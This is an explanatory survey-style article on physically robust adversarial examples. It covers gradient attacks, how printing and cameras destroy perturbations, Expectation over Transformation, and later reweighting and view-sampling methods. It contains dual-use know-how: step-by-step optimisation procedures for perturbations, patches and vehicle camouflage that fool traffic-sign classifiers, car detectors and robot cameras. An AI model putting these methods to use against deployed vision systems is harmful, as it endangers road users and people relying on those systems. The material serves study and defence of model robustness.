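# Adversarial Examples That Survive Physical Conditions and Image Transformations

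## How adversarial images are made, and why most fail in front of a camera

An adversarial example is an input altered so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong output while a person still sees the original content. In the best-known case, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), an image classifier labelled a photograph of a panda "gibbon" after a change too faint to notice. Most early research on such images dealt with digital files, where the model reads the exact pixel values the attacker wrote.

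A model in a phone or a car works from photographs of objects, taken at different distances and in different light. Most adversarial alterations that work on image files stop working once someone prints and photographs the images, though researchers have since learned to make others that survive.

### Making an image adversarial

An image classifier takes the pixel values of an image and returns a probability for each class on a fixed list. Its answer is the class with the highest probability. Top-1 accuracy is the share of images for which that answer is right, and top-5 accuracy is the share for which the right class is among the five most probable. The early experiments used convolutional neural networks from 2012 to 2015, most of them trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. The numbers below describe only those models.

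The loss measures how badly the network's output fits a given label. It is usually cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives that label. If the network gives the right label a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 0.11; at a probability of 0.01, it is 4.6. The gradient of the loss is the list of its rates of change with respect to each quantity that can vary. During training, engineers compute the gradient with respect to the network's parameters and adjust them to reduce the loss. An attacker leaves the parameters alone and computes the gradient with respect to the image's pixels, which shows how a small change in each pixel would affect the loss.

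An untargeted attack raises the loss for the true label to cause any wrong answer, while a targeted attack lowers the loss for one chosen wrong label. Both need the gradient, and computing it directly requires white-box access, meaning access to the model's parameters. With black-box access, the attacker sees only outputs. Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, call the black-box setting more realistic but defend white-box tests as a measure of the worst case. Attacks in this section are white-box unless stated otherwise.

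The perturbation is the difference between the altered image and the original. The perturbation budget is the largest perturbation the attacker may make. Size here is mostly measured by the max norm, so no single colour value may change by more than the budget, ε. Colour values run from 0 to 255, so ε = 16 allows every value to change by up to about 6% of the range. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, kept ε to 16 or less in their camera tests because people notice such changes as slight noise, if at all.

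Goodfellow and colleagues' fast gradient sign method spends the whole budget in one step:

$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x, y)\big)$$

- $x$ is the clean image, as a list of colour values.
- $x'$ is the adversarial image.
- $\epsilon$ is the perturbation budget.
- $y$ is the true class.
- $J(x, y)$ is the loss for image $x$ and label $y$.
- $\nabla_x J$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to each colour value.
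- $\operatorname{sign}$ keeps only the direction of each entry, +1 or −1.

Kurakin and colleagues turned this into an iterative method by taking many small steps and recomputing the gradient after each one:

$$x'_0 = x, \qquad x'_{i+1} = \operatorname{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\big\{x'_i + \alpha \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x'_i, y)\big)\big\}$$

- $x'_i$ is the image after $i$ steps.
- $\alpha$ is the step size, which was 1 in their experiments.
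- $\operatorname{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}$ pulls back any value that has moved more than $\epsilon$ from the original or has left the range 0 to 255.

At ε = 16 they took 20 steps. They also tried a targeted version, the least-likely-class method, which replaces $y$ with the class that the network considers least probable and steps in the opposite direction, so that the loss for that class falls. They wanted interesting mistakes, and an untargeted attack on ImageNet often only swaps one breed of sled dog for another, whereas the least likely class for a dog might be an aeroplane.

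Goodfellow and colleagues use a linear model to explain why such small changes can matter. The model's score is a weighted sum $w \cdot x$. Adding $\epsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}(w)$ to the input raises the score by $\epsilon m n$, where $n$ is the number of inputs and $m$ is the average size of a weight. The change to each input stays fixed while the effect on the score grows with $n$, and a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 inputs. Deep networks are not linear, but the researchers argue that they are close enough for this to work, and cite the success of a one-step attack as evidence. Random noise of the same size changes the score much less, because the increases and decreases it causes tend to cancel.

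This account also suggests that blurring the perturbation or shifting it onto neighbouring pixels would weaken the attack. The perturbation works through thousands of tiny changes, each with the same sign as the gradient at its pixel. After blurring or shifting, many of the changes would no longer match the gradient's sign.

### From file to object and back to file

A physical attack gives the world plenty of chances to do exactly that. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, a survey of more than 100 studies, split the route into manufacturing (the attacker prints or otherwise makes the pattern) and re-sampling (a sensor turns the object back into data). If the attacker computes a perturbation $\delta$, the model receives

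$$x + \mathcal{R}\big(\mathcal{M}(\delta), c\big),$$

where $\mathcal{M}$ stands for manufacturing, $\mathcal{R}$ for re-sampling and $c$ for the conditions at the time, such as light, weather, angle and distance.

A printer can reproduce only some of the colours that a file can specify, and it substitutes other colours for the rest. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, measured this for one printer and one material. They printed a chart of 216 colours, scanned it and compared the scan with the colours they had specified. The median difference was 14.4 on the CIEDE2000 scale, where about 1 is the smallest difference a person notices. Average chroma, the strength of the colours, fell by about 46%. This kind of shift is repeatable, so an attacker can measure it in advance. Lost detail is a worse problem, and it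 depends on both the printer's resolution and the paper. Wang and colleagues expect smooth art paper to preserve more of a pattern than rougher stock.

In *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World*, Biton, Shams and colleagues (2025) measured how much of an attack's effect is lost between the digital image and the camera. They made adversarial patches, which are visible printed regions with no limit on how far the colours may change, against two older object detectors (models that locate and label several objects in an image), YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN. Average confidence in the test objects was 0.97 without a patch and 0.66 with patches pasted in digitally. With the same patches printed on paper, it was 0.90, so about three quarters of the effect was lost. This happened under fairly favourable conditions, with a professional printer that costs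 about $35,000 and the camera half a metre away. *TRAP* (2026), on attacks against models that control robots, describes the same general failure of patches optimised only on a computer.

Biton and colleagues also report that 99.34% of pixels differed between the digital and the printed patches. That figure includes pixels that differed by only one level, and by the same measure 78% of pixels differed between photographs of an unchanged scene taken 30 seconds apart. The largest difference at any one pixel is more informative. It averaged 221 levels between the digital and printed patches, compared with 75 between the repeated photographs.

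An even change in lighting should do little damage to the adversarial pattern, because it brightens or darkens neighbouring pixels together and mostly preserves the differences between them. But glare or the edge of a shadow can completely overwhelm part of the pattern.

Viewing geometry does more damage. Shrestha and colleagues describe a decal two metres wide and 256 colour cells across on the roof of a vehicle, seen by an airborne camera whose pixels each cover 5.6 centimetres. About seven cells fall within the width of one pixel, and the sensor averages them into a single value. The 256 cells shrink to about 36 pixels, and fine alternations of colour are lost, however good the printer was. A slanted view also compresses the pattern in one direction, and any rotation misaligns the cells with the sensor's grid.

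The lens adds blur and the sensor adds noise. The camera's image processor then fills in the colours that each sensor pixel did not record (demosaicing), suppresses noise, adjusts tones and sharpens edges. Denoising removes faint variation from pixel to pixel, which is most of what a faint perturbation consists of. But Phan, Mannan and Heide (2021), in *Adversarial Imaging Pipelines*, argue that the processing can destroy, introduce or amplify adversarial patterns. To show this, they built perturbations that fooled a classifier in 92% of cases when its images came from one chosen processor. The perturbations were also optimised to keep the same classifier correct on images from other processors, so whether a perturbation works can depend on the make of camera.

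Many cameras save photos in JPEG format, which discards fine detail. *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images* (2016) found that compression often undid small perturbations made with the fast gradient sign method but failed against larger ones.

Finally, software crops the photograph and resizes the crop to the network's fixed input size, which is 224 by 224 pixels for GoogLeNet. Resizing makes each new pixel a mixture of neighbouring old ones, and very little resizing is enough to undo an ordinary adversarial image. In *Robust adversarial inputs*, Athalye (2017) enlarged an adversarial picture of a cat by a factor of 1.002, and the classifier Inception v3's top label changed from "desktop computer" back to "tabby cat". On an image 300 pixels wide, that zoom moves the outermost pixels by less than a third of a pixel.

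### A phone camera and an office printer

Given that list, it is a little surprising that any adversarial images survive. Kurakin and colleagues did nothing to make theirs more robust and counted how many survived. They printed clean and perturbed images side by side on an office printer at 600 dots per inch, then photographed the pages by hand with a Nexus 5X phone in ordinary indoor light, pointing the camera roughly straight at the paper. A program used QR codes in the corners of each page to locate it, correct the perspective and cut out each picture at its original size. Inception v3, the model they had used to compute the perturbations, then classified the pictures.

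Their measure is the destruction rate. Among images that the model labels correctly when clean and wrongly when perturbed, it is the share that the model labels correctly again after a transformation, in this case printing and photographing. A rate of 100% means that none of the adversarial images still causes an error.

They ran each method on 102 randomly picked images and on 102 "prefiltered" images. The prefiltered set included only cases in which the digital attack had already worked and the model gave its top answer a probability of at least 0.8. The table gives top-1 destruction rates.

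| Method | Images | ε = 16 | ε = 8 | ε = 4 | ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast (one step) | random | 12.5% | 33.3% | 46.7% | 61.1% |
| Basic iterative | random | 40.4% | 52.1% | 52.4% | 71.7% |
| Least likely class | random | 72.2% | 86.3% | 90.3% | 82.1% |
| Fast (one step) | prefiltered | 5.1% | 14.6% | 32.4% | 49.5% |
| Basic iterative | prefiltered | 60.0% | 64.7% | 77.5% | 80.8% |
| Least likely class | prefiltered | 87.5% | 88.9% | 91.9% | 93.1% |

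The samples are small. The 12.5% in the first row is based on about fifty images, because the fast method had fooled the model on only about half of the random set in digital form. But the methods rank in the same order in every column, and that order is the reverse of their digital ranking. At ε = 16 on random images, the least-likely-class method was the strongest digital attack, reducing Inception v3's accuracy to 1.0%, but it was the weakest once the images were printed and photographed, when accuracy was 60.0%. The fast method was almost as effective on the photographs, where accuracy was 36.4%, as on the digital images, where it was 36.3%.

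Kurakin and colleagues think the iterative methods find subtler perturbations, which the camera destroys more easily. The one-step fast method moves every colour value by the full ε in a single direction, so the perturbation can lose a lot of its signal and still work. The iterative methods repeatedly adjust the perturbation to the network's exact behaviour near one image. They don't always use the full budget, and the patterns they produce are visibly finer. The prefiltered rows, which cover the images with the most confident digital errors, fit this explanation. With the fast method, these images survived better than random ones. With both iterative methods they did worse than random images at nearly every budget, perhaps because the extra confidence came from details too fine to print. An attacker who chose iterative examples by how well they worked on screen would therefore tend to pick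 ones less likely to survive being printed and photographed.

None of this proves the explanation, which came after the result. The same researchers also tested it by applying simple digital transformations, one at a time, to 1,000 images, all at ε = 16. Changes of brightness and contrast destroyed fewer than 5% of the fast and basic iterative examples and fewer than 20% of the least-likely-class ones. Blur, noise and JPEG compression destroyed far more, up to 80 or 90% for the iterative methods. The fast examples again survived most often. We would expect this pattern if the examples fail because fine detail is lost.

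The destruction rate can overstate how well an attack survives, because it counts any wrong label as a survival and photographing a page causes some errors by itself. For example, the prefiltered least-likely-class images at ε = 2 probably had no adversarial effect left after being photographed, since Inception v3 classified slightly more of them correctly than the 92.2% it managed on the clean photographs in that set. Yet their destruction rate of 93.1% implies that about 7% were still adversarial. The effect of the fast method at ε = 16 clearly did survive, as the model was right on 81.8% of the clean photographs in the prefiltered set and 5.1% of the perturbed ones. The rate also ignores which wrong label the model gave, so it can't show whether a targeted attack still produced the intended label.

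### Cropping, distance and angle

Kurakin and colleagues used the QR codes to square up each photograph and restore its original size, which removed most of the effects of viewing angle and distance. Their experiment therefore mainly tested the effects of printing, lighting, lens and sensor. Images taken from a car driving towards a road sign aren't corrected in this way.

There was already evidence that a geometric change alone could make adversarial images fail. In *Foveation-based Mechanisms Alleviate Adversarial Examples*, Luo, Boix and colleagues (2015) tested adversarial images for three ImageNet classifiers without printing or photographing them. They cropped each image to a region containing most or all of the object and resized it to fit the network, which they call a foveation. AlexNet's top-5 accuracy was 78.4% on clean images and 0.5% on images with the smallest perturbation that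 caused an error. Cropping around the object brought it back to 78.0%. GoogLeNet and VGG recovered to about 83%.

Luo and colleagues explain this with the linear account above, but they found that the networks behave linearly only for small changes, and only in the part of the image where they recognise an object. Within that region, the score of a cropped adversarial image is the sum of one term from the cropped object and one from the cropped perturbation. Cropping barely reduces the first term, because the network was trained on objects at many positions and scales, but it shrinks the second because the network had no such training on perturbations. When they measured the two terms separately, cropping did weaken the perturbation's contribution more than the object's. They also tested whether cropping helps merely by removing distracting background, and found that this accounted for only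 about five percentage points.

An attacker can instead compute the perturbation for the cropped image. When Luo and colleagues tried this, AlexNet's accuracy fell to 1.8% on the crop they had targeted but recovered to 76.8% on a randomly shifted crop of the same picture. They concluded, optimistically, that a defender can always switch to a crop that the attacker did not plan for.

The smallest perturbation that causes an error only just causes it, however, so almost any disturbance might undo the error. After the crop, an attacker needed a perturbation roughly five to eight times larger, which makes the attack harder but not impossible. Luo and colleagues also made every perturbation for a single view and did not test an attacker who planned for many crops at once.

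Lu, Sibai and colleagues raised the same issue for physical objects in July 2017, in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*. They perturbed photographs of stop signs to fool either the YOLO object detector or a traffic-sign classifier, using the fast method, an iterative method and an older optimisation method called L-BFGS. For the fast method they set a budget of ε = 51, a fifth of the colour range and plainly visible, so that a failure would not simply reflect a weak attack. They printed the signs on A4 paper and photographed them from 0.5 and 1.5 metres, equivalent to viewing a full-size sign from several metres away.

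Distance made a large difference. Against the detector, increasing the distance from half a metre to a metre and a half raised the destruction rate from 32% to 86% for iterative perturbations, from 51% to 93% for L-BFGS, and from 78% to 82% for the fast method. But for fast perturbations made against the traffic-sign classifier, the rate fell from 70% to 22% over the same distances. Lu and colleagues attribute this to coarser patterns, which show up better from afar. Greater distance therefore does not always weaken a perturbation. Each one seems to work within a certain range and become less effective at nearer or farther distances.

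They then fixed poster-sized signs to a real stop sign and drove towards it with a camera on the windscreen, running the detector on two frames per second. Errors were rare. The detector labelled one perturbed sign a "sports ball" in two frames and a stop sign in the rest, and they attributed the error to low resolution rather than the perturbation. They also ran a small test of viewing angle with the camera about 20 centimetres from a poster, and the detector labelled a perturbed sign "toilet" from one direction and "stop sign" from all the others. They concluded that a car could take a majority vote over successive frames and mostly ignore the problem.

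The experiments support a weaker conclusion than the paper's title states. At 1.5 metres the detector found only 28% of the clean printed signs, so the comparison at that distance rests on few cases. Lu and colleagues concede that their attack on the detector was clumsy, with much of it directed at outputs unrelated to the stop-sign label. Other researchers later disputed the conclusion with attacks designed for detectors. The larger gap, which Luo and colleagues had also left two years before, is that all of these perturbations were computed for one fixed view, with no requirement that they work from others.

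Lu and colleagues closed their discussion by asking, "can one construct examples that are adversarial for many or most viewing conditions?" If such perturbations were impossible, they reasoned, adversarial examples might be a curiosity with little practical impact. If they were possible, researchers should learn a good deal from them about how deep networks represent patterns. Athalye replied directly in a post within about a week. His method was essentially to optimise a perturbation for its average effect over many distances and angles at once, an approach now known as Expectation over Transformation (EOT).

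## Optimising over a distribution of transformations

In *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) developed Athalye's approach into a general method and named it EOT. They released the paper in 2017 and published it at the International Conference on Machine Learning the next year. The classifier they attacked is long out of date, but attackers in 2026 still use the same objective or a close variant.

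### The objective

In an ordinary targeted attack on one image, the attacker looks for the altered image that gives the target class the highest log-probability while staying close to the original:

$$\max_{x'} \; \log P(y_t \mid x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert x' - x \rVert_p < \epsilon, \quad x' \in [0,1]^n$$

- $x$ is the original image and $x'$ the altered one.
- $y_t$ is the target class, and $P(y_t \mid x')$ is the probability the classifier gives it.
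- $\lVert \cdot \rVert_p$ is a measure of size, such as the max norm.
- $\epsilon$ is the perturbation budget.
- $n$ is the number of colour values, which here run from 0 to 1 instead of 0 to 255.

This is the same as minimising the cross-entropy loss for the target class. The formula has no term for a camera, so it applies only when the classifier receives exactly $x'$.

In EOT the classifier receives $t(x')$ instead, where $t$ is a transformation drawn at random from a distribution $T$ that the attacker chooses. One draw might rotate the image by ten degrees and darken it, and the next might enlarge it and add noise. The attacker maximises the average over draws:

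$$\max_{x'} \; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\big[\log P(y_t \mid t(x'))\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\big[d(t(x'), t(x))\big] < \epsilon, \quad x' \in [0,1]^n$$

Here $\mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}$ means the average over transformations drawn from $T$, and $d$ is a distance between two images.

The constraint has changed too, and now limits the expected perceived distance between the two images after both have gone through the same transformation. A rotation by itself therefore adds nothing to this distance. The new definition makes little difference for flat pictures. It matters more when $x$ is the colour pattern on a solid object, as with the 3D-printed turtle that the same researchers got a classifier to label "rifle", because the attacker cares how different the object looks, and comparing two texture files measures that poorly.

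Keeping the average distance under a hard limit would take a complicated correction at every step. Athalye and colleagues therefore turn the limit into a penalty, which is known as the Lagrangian form of the problem:

$$\max_{x'} \; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\Big[\log P(y_t \mid t(x')) - \lambda \, \big\lVert \mathrm{LAB}(t(x')) - \mathrm{LAB}(t(x)) \big\rVert_2\Big]$$

The weight $\lambda$ sets the penalty on visible change. A larger $\lambda$ gives a fainter perturbation and a weaker attack. The attacker now chooses $\lambda$ instead of a perturbation budget, and learns the size of the perturbation only after optimising.

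LAB is a colour space with one axis for lightness and two for colour (green to red and blue to yellow). It is designed so that colours the same distance apart look about equally different to people, which isn't true of ordinary red, green and blue values. LAB distance is still only a stand-in for human vision, because it adds up differences pixel by pixel, and scattered specks can get the same score as a solid shape. Many of the resulting images looked identical to the originals, but the researchers say that others had noticeable perturbations.

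### One step of the optimisation

Nobody can compute the average over every possible transformation, but a random sample is enough. The gradient of an average equals the average of the gradients, as Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) point out in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, so the attacker can estimate it from a few draws. One step goes like this:

1. Draw $K$ transformations $t_1, \dots, t_K$ independently from $T$.
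2. Apply each of them to the current altered image and to the original.
3. For each pair, compute the gradient of the bracketed expression above with respect to $x'$.
4. Average the $K$ gradients.
5. Move $x'$ a small distance in the direction of the average.
6. Clip any colour value that has left the range 0 to 1.

In symbols, with $F_k$ for the bracketed expression under transformation $t_k$ and $\eta$ for the step size:

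$$x' \leftarrow \operatorname{Clip}_{[0,1]}\Big\{x' + \eta \cdot \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \nabla_{x'} F_k(x')\Big\}$$

The third step only works if the attacker can differentiate through the transformation. For flat images, Athalye and colleagues use transformations of the form $t(x) = Ax + b$. The matrix $A$ moves and mixes pixels, which covers rotation, scaling and shifting, and $b$ adds brightness or noise. The chain rule multiplies the gradient at the transformed image by the transpose of $A$, which carries each entry back to the pixels it came from. The gradients from all the views then refer to the same pixels, so the attacker can add them up.

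Each optimisation step samples new transformations, so the perturbation can't end up working for only a few views. Some attacks from the same period instead optimised over a fixed set of photographs. This requires taking many photographs for every new example, which Athalye and colleagues suggest may be infeasible for many objects.

Ye, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *DIGN*, give the expected squared error of the averaged gradient as $V/K$, where $V$ is the variance of the gradient across transformations and $K$ is the number of transformations drawn. Halving the typical error therefore takes four times as many draws. In practice, attackers tend to take many noisy steps with few draws each, since errors from different steps partly cancel.

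### Two pixels and a swap

A two-pixel example shows what the averaging does. A linear model gives the pixels weights (3, −2) and makes an error when its score exceeds 0. The two pixels are equal in the clean image, which has a score of −0.1. A change of view may swap the pixels, as a crude substitute for rotation. A swap leaves the clean image unchanged, so its score stays at −0.1.

An attacker who plans for the unswapped view brightens the first pixel and darkens the second. Changing each by ε raises the score by 3ε + 2ε = 5ε, so a change of just over 0.02 per pixel causes an error. But if the pixels then swap places, the perturbation (0.02, −0.02) becomes (−0.02, 0.02) and lowers the score by 0.1 to −0.2, which is further from an error than the clean image's score.

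To survive both views, a perturbation $(a, b)$ has to satisfy two conditions:

$$3a - 2b > 0.1 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 3b - 2a > 0.1$$

Adding them gives $a + b > 0.2$, so at least one pixel must change by more than 0.1. Brightening both pixels by just over 0.1 is enough, so the attack is still possible, but the second view makes the required pixel change five times as large.

EOT finds this solution if both views are equally likely. The gradients of the score are (3, −2) for one view and (−2, 3) for the other, and they average to (0.5, 0.5), so the attacker brightens both pixels equally. Averaging cancels the parts of the gradients that would change the two pixels in opposite directions, leaving a coarser pattern in which neighbouring pixels change together.

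Ye and colleagues state the general rule that, for small perturbations with a max-norm budget ε, one shared perturbation can raise the average loss by at most $\epsilon \lVert \mathbb{E}\, g \rVert_1$, where $g$ is the gradient for a random transformation and $\lVert \cdot \rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries. An attacker who could make a separate perturbation for each draw would gain $\epsilon\, \mathbb{E} \lVert g \rVert_1$. In the example, with the score in place of the loss, the two amounts are ε and 5ε, which explains the factor of five.

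The mean gradient in this example is also hard to estimate from a sample. The gradients have a variance of 12.5, while the squared length of their mean is only 0.5. By the $V/K$ formula, the attacker needs 25 draws to reduce the typical error to the length of the mean gradient.

With weights (1, −1), the attack is impossible with any budget, because the conditions $a - b > 0.1$ and $b - a > 0.1$ contradict each other. The average gradient is also zero. This doesn't rule out robust adversarial examples for deep networks, which are nonlinear and have far more than two inputs, but it does show that they aren't guaranteed to exist. The model has to respond to some change in roughly the same way across the views, and only experiments can show whether a real classifier does.

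### A thousand images

Athalye and colleagues tested this on Inception v3, with white-box access. They took the first 1,000 images of the ImageNet validation set, picked a random target class for each and ran EOT with one fixed λ. They drew each parameter uniformly from these ranges:

| Transformation | Range |
|---|---|
| Scale | 0.9 to 1.4 |
| Rotation | −22.5° to 22.5° |
| Lightening or darkening | −0.05 to 0.05 |
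| Gaussian noise (standard deviation) | 0 to 0.1 |
| Position | anywhere in the frame |

On the 0-to-255 scale, the brightness shift is at most about 13 levels, and the noise has a standard deviation of up to about 25. Kurakin and colleagues had earlier limited their perturbation to 16 levels, so the noise could be larger than that perturbation.

The researchers then tested each image under 1,000 new random transformations. Their main measure is adversariality, the share of sampled transformations under which the classifier outputs the attacker's chosen class. It averaged 96.4%, with a standard deviation of 4.4 points between images, compared with 0.01% for the unaltered images. Accuracy fell from 70.0% on the transformed originals to 0.9% on the transformed adversarial images. In the remaining 2.7% of adversarial views, the classifier output a class that was neither correct nor the attacker's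 choice.

This test is much stricter than the destruction rate, because only one randomly chosen label out of 1,000 counted as a success. The result also undercuts Luo and colleagues' hope of defending by switching crops, because an attacker can optimise for a range of crops at once.

The experiment only partly answers Lu and colleagues' question about viewing conditions. It took place entirely on a computer, and the test transformations came from the same distribution as those used in the optimisation. The largest scale was about 1.6 times the smallest, whereas Lu and colleagues had varied their camera distance by a factor of three. None of the transformations tilted the image away from the viewer, blurred it or compressed it. The transformations also somewhat reduced Inception v3's accuracy, which is 78.0% on ordinary ImageNet images.

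In preliminary experiments, Athalye and colleagues found that universal perturbations are not inherently robust to transformation either, even though they cause errors when added to almost any image.

### Breadth against budget

An attacker can choose a wider distribution, but the perturbation then usually has to be larger. Athalye and colleagues report that surviving rotations of up to 30° takes a smaller perturbation than surviving rotation, shifting and rescaling together. Their textures for solid objects, which had to work from every side, were on average about 100 times farther from the originals than the flat images were (5.9 × 10⁻³ against 5.6 × 10⁻⁵ per pixel). They chose λ differently in the two experiments, so the comparison isn't clean, but the difference is in the direction the two-pixel example would suggest. If a perturbation has to work in every view, adding views can only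 shrink the set of perturbations that qualify.

If the distribution is broad enough, no perturbation will work across it. The researchers give the example of a transformation that replaces every pixel with a random value, after which even people could not recognise the image. The method can also fail on a modest distribution if the perturbation budget is too small.

When the attacker can't increase the perturbation budget, optimising over a wider range of transformations lowers peak success instead. Fendley, Lennon and colleagues (2020) measured this in *Jacks of All Trades, Masters Of None*, using adversarial patches against ResNet-50, a 2015 ImageNet classifier. A patch's colours are already unrestricted, so at a fixed size the attacker has no budget left to increase. They optimised patches for 100 target classes over ranges of rotation that widened in steps of 36°, then tested each patch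 on 512 images at all angles. Patches optimised for a wide range had higher average success but lower peak success than patches optimised for a narrow one.

Patches optimised for random positions in the image, however, did nearly as well as patches optimised and tested at a chosen position. This is probably because a convolutional network responds to a shifted pattern in much the same way, so the gradients from different positions mostly point in similar directions. Patches optimised at large sizes were more likely to work at small sizes than patches optimised at small sizes were to work at large ones. Fendley and colleagues think that because a larger patch has more pixels, the optimisation relies less on any single one and produces patterns that remain visible at low resolution.

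A distribution that is too narrow can be just as bad. In *AdvScene*, Yuan and Zhang (2026) rebuilt real scenes as 3D models from photographs, placed fixed patches in them and rendered the result from many viewpoints. They compared patches made without EOT to patches made with weak, strong and very strong ranges of transformation. Patches made without EOT almost never worked once the camera moved, and the weak range helped only slightly. The strong range made the patch work across a much larger set of distances and angles, but the very strong range gave no consistent further gain. They call this a threshold effect, meaning that the range has to be wide enough to match what the camera will encounter, and widening it beyond that helps little. Most of the benefit came from geometric transformations.

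EOT guarantees nothing outside the chosen distribution, as Athalye and colleagues acknowledge. The objective doesn't include the excluded views, so the perturbation's effect there may persist by luck, or it may reverse, as it did when the two pixels traded places. This is always a concern for physical attacks, because the simulated distribution only approximates what printers, lights and cameras do. The researchers found that a crude approximation was good enough for their objects and classifier, but the method doesn't guarantee that it will be for others.

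### Average case and worst case

EOT doesn't guarantee success in every view inside the distribution either, because it optimises an average. Suppose the two pixels in the example trade places only one time in ten. The average gradient of the score is then 0.9 × (3, −2) + 0.1 × (−2, 3) = (2.5, −1.5). An attacker who follows it brightens the first pixel and darkens the second, as if the swap never happened. This fools the model 90% of the time with a budget of just over 0.02. A larger budget doesn't help with the other 10%, because it lowers the score in the swapped view further. The attacker makes the same change, and fails in the swapped view, whenever the probability of a swap is below 40%.

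Whether this matters depends on the attacker's goal. An attack that works in 90% of independent frames would easily win the majority vote that Lu and colleagues proposed. An attacker who gets only one photograph, or can't predict which view will count, has more reason to care about the worst view.

The logarithm in the EOT objective helps a little by making views in which the attack fails contribute more to the next step than views in which it already works. Raising the target class's probability from 0.01 to 0.5 in one view adds 3.9 to that view's log-probability, while raising it from 0.5 to 0.99 adds only 0.7. Rare views still contribute little, as do views that barely respond to the perturbation.

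The alternative is to minimise the attacker's loss in the worst view. That turns the problem into a minimum over perturbations of a maximum over transformations, and the maximum is hard to find when there are endless transformations to search. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards A Unified Min-Max Framework for Adversarial Exploration and Robustness*, made the search manageable by grouping transformations into $K$ types and giving each type an adjustable weight:

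$$\min_{\delta} \; \max_{w} \; \sum_{i=1}^{K} w_i \, \mathbb{E}_{t \sim p_i}\big[f(t(x + \delta))\big] - \frac{\gamma}{2} \Big\lVert w - \frac{\mathbf{1}}{K} \Big\rVert_2^2$$

- $\delta$ is the perturbation, which must stay within the budget.
- $p_i$ is the distribution of transformations of type $i$.
- $f$ is the attacker's loss, which is low when the attack works.
- $w_i$ is the weight of type $i$. The weights are never negative and add up to 1.
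- $\mathbf{1}/K$ is the list of equal weights.
- $\gamma$ sets the penalty for moving away from equal weights.

The attacker alternates between a step that improves the perturbation and a step that shifts weight towards the types with the highest loss. When γ is very large, the weights stay equal and the method reduces to EOT. When γ is zero, all the weight goes to the type with the highest loss, though the method still averages over the draws within each type.

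Wang and colleagues compared equal and adjustable weights on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, using four older classifiers. They counted an attack as a full success only if it fooled the classifier on the image itself and on five altered versions (flipped horizontally, flipped vertically, brightened, gamma-corrected and cropped). Equal weights achieved this for 56 to 72% of images, depending on the classifier, and adjustable weights for 60 to 77%, an average relative gain of 9.39%. For one classifier, adjustable weights cut accuracy on horizontally flipped images, where the attack was weaker, from 20.5% to 13.2%, while accuracy on unflipped images rose only from 8.0% to 9.2%. The plain average success rate also rose by about a percentage point, which can happen because EOT minimises an average loss, and that isn't quite the same as maximising the number of errors.

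Reweighting can work poorly if one transformation is much easier than the rest. In *Generating Adversarial Examples with Task Oriented Multi-Objective Optimization* (2023), the vertical flip dominated a joint optimisation over seven transformations of CIFAR images, which made the joint method weaker than the simpler ones. Shifting effort towards the transformations under which the attack had not yet succeeded solved the problem, but the final advantage over the min-max method was only 0.6% on CIFAR-10 and 1.1% on CIFAR-100.

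All of these methods check their results by sampling, which can't prove that an example works under every transformation. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) seeks a proof that covers a whole range of geometric parameters, such as every rotation between two angles. Its method computes a set of images that contains everything the range can produce, then uses a verifier to prove that the classifier makes the error on the entire set. The set also contains images that no transformation in the range would produce, so the proof can fail even when a perturbation works across the whole range.

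### Choosing which views to sample

Most later work keeps the EOT objective but changes how the attacker samples views or combines their gradients. The simplest change is to sample difficult views more often. *Universal Camouflage Attack on Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) found that its car camouflage was weak at 22.5° and manually changed the sampling ratio of three viewing angles from 1:1:1 to 3:1:1.

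Lou, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *R-PGA*, automate the choice. They also work on camouflage that hides cars from object detectors, and they noticed that three earlier EOT methods failed at similar combinations of camera angles, whatever the pattern on the car. They blame uniform sampling, in which gradients from the easy views drown out those from the hard ones early on. Their method divides the viewing conditions into bins and keeps a difficulty score $s_i$ for each, a running average of the attacker's loss there. It then draws bin $i$ with probability

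$$P(c_i) = \frac{\exp(s_i/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(s_j/\tau)},$$

where τ controls how strongly the sampling favours difficult bins.

They show that this amounts to minimising a smooth upper bound on the worst-case loss, the log-sum-exp function $\tau \log \sum_i \exp(L_i/\tau)$, where $L_i$ is the loss in bin $i$. Its gradient is an average of the gradients in the bins, weighted by the probabilities above with $L_i$ in place of $s_i$. The match is therefore exact only when the scores equal the current losses. It is approximate when the scores are running averages, because these lag behind the current losses.

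The bound is also loose at their setting of τ = 1. If the loss in a view is the detector's confidence, between 0 and 1, then once the scores have settled, the hardest bin is sampled at most about 2.7 times as often as the easiest. Sampling therefore favours hard views only moderately, which is well short of worst-case optimisation.

The new sampling still helped. Lou and colleagues measured average precision, a score from 0 to 1 that reflects both how many objects a detector finds and how many of its reports are right. Across six detectors and a range of simulated views, it was 0.613 for an unpainted car, 0.097 for their camouflage without the new sampling and 0.068 with it. These are averages over views, so they don't show how much the camouflage improved at its worst view.

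The order of the views may also matter. In *Beyond the Patch*, Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026) optimised a bottle texture to mislead a robot arm that has a camera on its wrist and starts 25 to 80 centimetres away. They argue that optimising for all distances at once produces conflicting goals, because only coarse features are visible from afar while fine detail matters up close. So they begin with mostly distant views and move towards close ones in five stages. This order makes sense because a camera averages fine detail, so whatever the later stages add for close views will largely vanish at a distance and should do little damage to the coarse pattern.

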